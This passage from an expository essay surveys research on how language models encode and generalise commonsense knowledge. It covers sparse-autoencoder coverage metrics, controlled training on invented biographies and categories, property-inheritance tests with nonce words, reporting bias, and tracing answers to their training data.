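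So far, though, simple trained tools work better on many practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who only wants to flag implausible sentences would probably do better with a probe than with a catalogue of neurons or features.

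### Measuring what is left over

A list of a model's features always leaves something out, and researchers measure how much in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the listed features reproduce. This share was at least 65% for the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic built for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the largest of which had 34 million features.

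That share is a poor guide to importance. J-lens vectors account for less than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of an unspoken concept such as "China" into its J-space part and the rest, swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of two-step questions, while swapping the rest, which held 85% to 90% of the variation, changed it on only 28%. Conversely, even if a method leaves very little variation unexplained, that remainder might contain the piece of knowledge someone is looking for.

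Another method puts the rebuilt activations x̂ back into the model in place of the originals and checks how much its predictions suffer. Researchers often report the result as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original),

where L_zero is the loss when they set the activations to zero. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with rebuilt activations is 2.4 and the loss with zeros is 10. The autoencoder then recovers 95% of the loss, which sounds excellent. But setting activations to zero wrecks the model, so almost anything looks good beside it.

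Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested a more demanding comparison, with models trained using less computing power. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer methods may do better, but the comparison is still useful because a small increase in loss can mean a large drop in ability. This is also a reason for caution about the 2.9% in Goodfire's test.

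Average loss is an especially weak measure of whether a catalogue covers common sense. Suppose removing everything a model encodes about melting ice raised its loss by 5 on one word in a million and left the other words unaffected. The average would rise by 0.000005, which is too small for any published test to detect. A catalogue could therefore score almost perfectly and still have no entry for what happens to ice in the sun.

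Researchers can check how complete a catalogue of features is by starting from things the model demonstrably knows and counting how many appear in it. Anthropic's team did this on a small scale in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the team's largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The model clearly represented the others in some way, so the lack of a feature didn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. The same check would work for common sense, using a few thousand everyday judgements that a model makes consistently, such as what melts, what floats and what breaks.

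### Looking up a belief

To look up whether a model has learned that ice melts when warmed, researchers would need a catalogue whose entries record how concepts are connected. Separate entries for "teacher", "buy" and "laptop" can't show that the teacher is the one buying. Even an entry for "the teacher buys the laptop" would have to show whether the model represents this as true or only as part of a story.

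Researchers would also have to show that the entry predicts behaviour in new cases. If the entry represents the belief, its activity should predict the model's answers about a snowman in March, an ice lolly on a dashboard and a frozen pipe near a heater, and changing the entry should change all three answers. The model's answers about ice in a freezer and sand in the sun should stay the same. Goodfire already tests predictions about when a neuron fires, and the J-lens swaps already change several answers at once, but nobody has yet combined the two methods for an everyday belief.

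## What can be learned by controlling what a model is trained on?

Suppose a model predicts that a snowman will shrink in March. It may have inferred this from what it encodes about ice and warmth, or it may be repeating one of the many sentences people have written about melting snowmen. Researchers usually can't tell which if the model was trained on the web, because they don't know everything its training data contained about snowmen. Test questions also leak into web text, so the model may have been trained on the same questions used to test it.

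Some researchers write part of the training text themselves, so they know which answers the model could have memorised and which it had to infer. They can also check a probe, or any other reading of the model's internals, against what they know the model should encode.

### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The place of work followed from the employer, but a program picked the other details at random, so general knowledge couldn't help a model guess them. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger is born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studies communications at MIT and works at Meta.

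Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2 models only on these biographies. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had been trained on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

A model trained on one biography per person learned the text almost perfectly. Given the start of a biography, it predicted the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Changing the biographies solved this problem, while a larger model, more passes through the text and many different fine-tuning settings did not.

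| What the model read about each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, facts always in the same order | 9.7 |
| One biography, facts in random order | 4.4 |
| Five biographies, reworded, same order | 41 |
| Five biographies, same wording, different orders | 70 |
| Five biographies, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

To find out why, the researchers trained simple probes to read each attribute from the last layer's activations at several points in a biography. In the model that had read one biography per person in a fixed order, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked Meta to the combination of Anya's birthday, birthplace, university and major, rather than to Anya herself. In the model trained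 on five varied biographies per person, the probe could read the employer almost perfectly right after the person's name, before the biography had given any facts.

Across the different training sets, the more accurately a probe could read the attributes from a name alone, the more questions the fine-tuned model answered correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't delete this information from the models' internal states at the name to see whether the answers failed, so they haven't shown directly that the models used it. But changing the training text changed both the probes' accuracy and the models' answers, which is stronger evidence that the models used the information than one accurate probe in one model would be.

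The model could answer most questions about people with only one biography each if its training data also included varied biographies of other people. When the researchers added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them, accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect, so the model seems to have learned from the extra biographies to attach this kind of fact to a name.

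### What carries over to common sense

The biographies are very unlike common sense. Each attribute belongs to one person and has one correct value, with no exceptions. The researchers also made every fact except the place of work impossible to infer from the others, whereas knowing that ice melts is useful mainly because it lets us draw conclusions about things like snowmen and frozen pipes.

The gap in the biography experiments between reproducing a text and answering questions about it probably exists for common sense too. A model could complete a familiar warning about metal in microwaves without being able to use the information when someone asks about reheating a foil-wrapped potato. Varied wording is also likely to have a similar effect. It should favour common sense in one respect, because text mentions ice in far more settings than it mentions any one person's birthday. But most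 of that text only assumes that ice melts, whereas the biographies stated every fact outright.

### A wug is a robin

Researchers can test inference rather than recall by telling a model about something that doesn't exist. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) used invented words such as "wug" to study property inheritance, the inference from what is true of a kind to what is true of its members. For example, if a wug is a robin, then a wug can fly.

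The first test checked whether models know what real things can do, by comparing the probability of "can fly" after "A robin" and after "A penguin". The second test put an invented word between the animal and the property, and the third added a second invented animal as a distraction. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 models on about 13,800 pairs of animals, where guessing would score 50%.

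| Example of a correct sentence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A robin can fly. | 67.1 |
| A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9 |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2 |
| The same, but with the sentence about the dax in the middle | 47.2 |

Some of the apparent inheritance in the second row is spurious. When a model got the real animals the wrong way round, it still answered correctly about the wug 41.3% of the time. A model that had reasoned from its own belief about robins and penguins would have got these wrong.

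The last two rows differ only in the order of their facts. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, scored 26 points below chance when the distraction came last, even on animals it had judged correctly. It evidently tended to assign the property to whichever invented animal the text had mentioned most recently. The largest GPT-3 model also scored below chance on a small sample of these items.

Current assistants would very likely solve this puzzle, but the shortcut persisted for a while. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, a 2024 follow-up, gave 12 models worked examples and instructions before the test. Their accuracy improved, but they often relied on word position when the examples allowed it. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) reverses the task. The model has to infer what an invented thing is like from linking words such as "because" or "but" in a sentence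 about it, as a reader often can.

### Membership or resemblance?

A model could infer that robins share a property of birds because it encodes that robins are birds, or because robins resemble birds in general. Both influence people, who are more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated the two explanations by asking questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The questions also covered relatively untypical birds, such as penguins, and non-birds that resemble birds, such as bees. Four models with 2 billion to 9 billion weights answered correctly for 79% to 90% of pairs. Their tendency to answer yes also rose with resemblance, with correlations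 of 0.59 to 0.68 when resemblance was measured by people's judgements of which objects are alike.

The team then looked for the part of the activations that carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". Their method, distributed alignment search, is a trained form of activation patching:

1. Take two prompts, one about birds and robins and one about birds and orchids.
2. Learn a new set of axes for the activations at one layer and word position, so that a few of the axes carry the judgement.
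3. Copy the values on those axes from the orchid prompt into the robin prompt and leave the rest alone.
4. Check whether the answer about robins changes from yes to no, as it should if those axes carry the judgement.

On new pairs, the swap had the expected effect 80% to 85% of the time, and it worked best around the last token of the second noun, in the early to middle layers. As a control, the team trained the same method to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of yes and no, and this version always did worse. But on pairs where membership and resemblance conflict, such as penguins and bees, the swap's success rate fell to between 63% and 67%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations entangle membership with resemblance.

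The models' own mistakes may explain part of that fall. For each model, the success rate on ordinary pairs nearly matches the model's accuracy on the questions. If a model wrongly treats bees as birds, copying its judgement about bees gives the wrong answer, even if the method has found exactly the right axes. The models' judgements clearly draw on resemblance, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also encode membership separately.

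### Inventing the categories as well

These models had already read a lot about birds. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) instead used invented things with invented properties, and mixed sentences about them into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. Eight things formed a family tree of four pairs and two groups of four. No sentence mentioned the tree, so it could only be inferred from which properties the things shared. Things in the same pair had six properties in common, things in the same group but different pairs had four, and things in different groups had two.

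One member of a pair also had an extra property, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". The question was whether the model would extend it to the other member, the ruper, without having read that rupers chubble bragely. The researchers compared the probability of this property P with the probabilities of six properties C_i that belonged to things outside the pair:

advantage = log p(P | ruper) − (1/6) Σ log p(C_i | ruper).

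If the model gives "bragely" a probability of 4% and each of the other endings 1%, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero means the model doesn't favour the closest relative.

The models did favour it. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so that nothing linked the members of a pair, the advantage disappeared. A web-trained model can't provide this kind of evidence. Here, the researchers know that the training text didn't state the inferred fact, and they know which sentences made the inference possible.

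They could also check the models' activations against the true tree. Grouping the activations for the eight names by similarity recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M. The grouping method can only produce balanced trees of this shape, but there are 315 ways to arrange eight names in one, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The same method failed on the models before they were trained on the new sentences. The team didn't alter the activations, so it is still unclear whether the models use this arrangement to extend properties.

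Larger models extended the properties less when trained on the same amount of invented text. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that learning the pattern becomes less necessary, and they confirmed that larger Pythia models did memorise faster. Developers normally train larger models on more data, so this result doesn't show that the largest models generalise poorly. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not be the only difference between them.

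The facts and the generalisation both faded within a few hundred training steps once the invented sentences were no longer in the training data. A prompt that grouped the things differently could also override what the model had learned in training.

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), another controlled study, points to a less favourable result. It tests the model separately on invented nouns that appeared in the training text and on nouns the model has never seen. An overhypothesis is a general rule about how categories work, for example that things with the same name usually have the same shape. As the title indicates, the study found that the model retrieved trained examples but did not learn the broader rule. Whether a model generalises may therefore depend heavily on the kind of pattern in the text.

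### Murders, breaths and bananas

In these artificial worlds, the text includes every shared property. Real text has reporting bias, so how often it mentions something is a poor guide to how common that thing is. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, give counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "blinked" 391,000 times. "Was late" is about 15 times as frequent as "was on time".

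Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared real frequencies, taken from published American statistics, with counts from web text and with the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On their error measure, where zero is a perfect match, the web counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each, so the models were further from reality than the web counts. The models did better on some ordinary actions, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying, and BERT's most likely ending for "The person is ..." was "killed".

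BERT could give these answers even if it encodes breathing as more common than killing. Its task was to predict a word in a text, and hardly anybody writes "The person is breathing" unless there is some doubt about it.

Colour allows a clearer test, because researchers can ask directly which colour is typical. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had people rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Colour words also accompany 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20.3% for objects such as shirts and cars that can be any colour.

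Paik and colleagues found that the answers of the small models of the time matched the text more closely than they matched people's answers. A year later, *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with much larger models. The table shows how often each source gave the right colour for the 198 objects that have only one.

| Source | No examples (%) | Five examples in the prompt (%) |
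|---|---|---|
| Word counts from books | 43.9 | – |
| RoBERTa Large | 42.9 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 40.4 | – |
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM, 62 billion weights | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | 53.0 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 71.2 | 82.3 |

The largest models did far better than the word counts. Of ten apparent errors that Liu and colleagues examined for the largest PaLM model, only one was clearly wrong (red picnic baskets), and the others were debatable.

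The five examples raised that model's score by 28 points, though it can't have learned the colours of nearly 200 other objects from them. The examples probably made clear that the question was about typical objects rather than about what people write. The model had therefore already encoded many colours that the plain question did not bring out.

It is less certain how the large models learned the colours. They may have inferred an object's typical colour from indirect evidence or memorised longer passages that state it. The word counts cover only colours that come directly before the object, so they miss sentences such as "Bananas turn yellow as they ripen", and Liu and colleagues didn't have the models' training text. People can also learn colours from text and conversation. Kauf and colleagues mention a study in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals were consistent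 with the limited information in what sighted people say.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Developers pretrain a model on general text and then fine-tune it on examples of a particular task. When a fine-tuned model answers commonsense questions well, the knowledge could come from either stage. An inspection of the fine-tuned model might therefore describe something that fine-tuning added.

*Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (Da et al., 2021) tested this with the 2020 version of ATOMIC, which has 1.33 million entries covering 23 kinds of relation. Some models were fine-tuned on all the training entries and others on only three per relation, 69 in total. The models then wrote inferences about events and objects that weren't in the training entries. The table shows the percentage of these inferences that people judged plausible.

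| Model | No examples | Three examples per relation | All training entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36.6 | 40.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 | 39.9 | 71.7 (in the prompt) | – |
| T5, 11 billion weights | – | 75.7 | 86.4 |

After fine-tuning on 69 examples, T5 could write that someone who wants to learn to sing will want to take voice lessons. So few examples can't contain much knowledge about singing, pets and job interviews. Da and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model an "interface" for expressing what it learned in pretraining.

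The GPT-3 result is the strongest evidence for this. Its acceptance rate rose by 32 points, even though the examples were in the prompt and its weights didn't change. The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 XL, which gained almost nothing from 69 examples but a lot from the full set. It may have learned new facts from ATOMIC, or a smaller model may just need more examples to learn the interface.

Da and colleagues also measured how much the average weight changed during fine-tuning in each part of a smaller T5 model. The attention layers changed most, especially in the decoder, which generates the answer, and the MLP layers changed little. This fits the idea that MLP layers store knowledge and fine-tuning doesn't change it. But a small average change can still matter, since the ROME method replaces a fact by editing one MLP layer.

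These results make it more likely that the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL that Gupta and colleagues traced was drawing on knowledge it had before fine-tuning. However, Da and colleagues have less evidence of this for GPT-2 XL than for the other models they studied.

### Tracing an answer to its source

When developers publish a model's whole training text, researchers can search it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models. While a user reads an answer, the tool highlights passages that occur word for word in the training data, which runs to trillions of tokens, and shows the documents that contain them. If an assistant explains that a glass bottle will crack in the freezer because water expands, the user can check whether the same wording appears in a kitchen tip the model was trained on.

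Searching for exact matches misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first, because each new name broke up the match. Short answers are also hard to trace because too many documents contain the same few words. In *DebugLM* (2026), a standard keyword search never identified the right source for answers from one test. *DebugLM* instead trains a model to name the dataset behind each answer, which narrows the search but doesn't identify a document.

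A matching document also may not be the one the model learned from. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) explains that researchers seldom know which training example was responsible for a prediction, and proposes adding new facts to the training text so that the source is known.

Commonsense knowledge is even harder to trace. A search for "ice melts" would return a huge number of documents, and removing any one of them would probably not affect the model. A search for the rule that people must be awake to eat might return none. The tool is therefore most useful for detecting possible copying. If the model's exact answer appears in its training text, the answer is poor evidence of inference, but even if it doesn't appear, the model may have learned it from a paraphrase.

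### Small worlds and large models

Results from artificial text may apply more widely. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), earlier work established that small models trained on the invented biographies store and use facts much as large models do. Allen-Zhu and Li also got similar results from more natural biographies written by a Llama model. Some findings can also be checked in ordinary training. For example, Lepori and colleagues tracked the order in which OLMo 2 learned to distinguish kinds of implausible event.

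The artificial worlds still differ from the web in ways that could change the outcome. Sobotka and colleagues put their invented facts into every batch of training text for 5,000 steps, because the models failed to memorise them when they appeared less often. Everyday rules appear irregularly in real text, mixed with jokes, fiction and mistakes. An artificial world of eight things arranged in a perfect tree also can't show how a model handles overlapping categories, such as animals that are both pets and pests.

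Neither the biographies nor the invented tree contains exceptions, which are the most important omission for common sense. Researchers could add them quite easily by inventing 20 kinds of animal in one category and writing that 18 of them swim and one doesn't, without saying whether the last one does. A model with something like common sense should predict that the last kind swims and still answer that the exception doesn't. It should also withdraw the prediction if the text mentions that the last kind shares an unusual feature, such as a heavy shell, with the one that can't swim.
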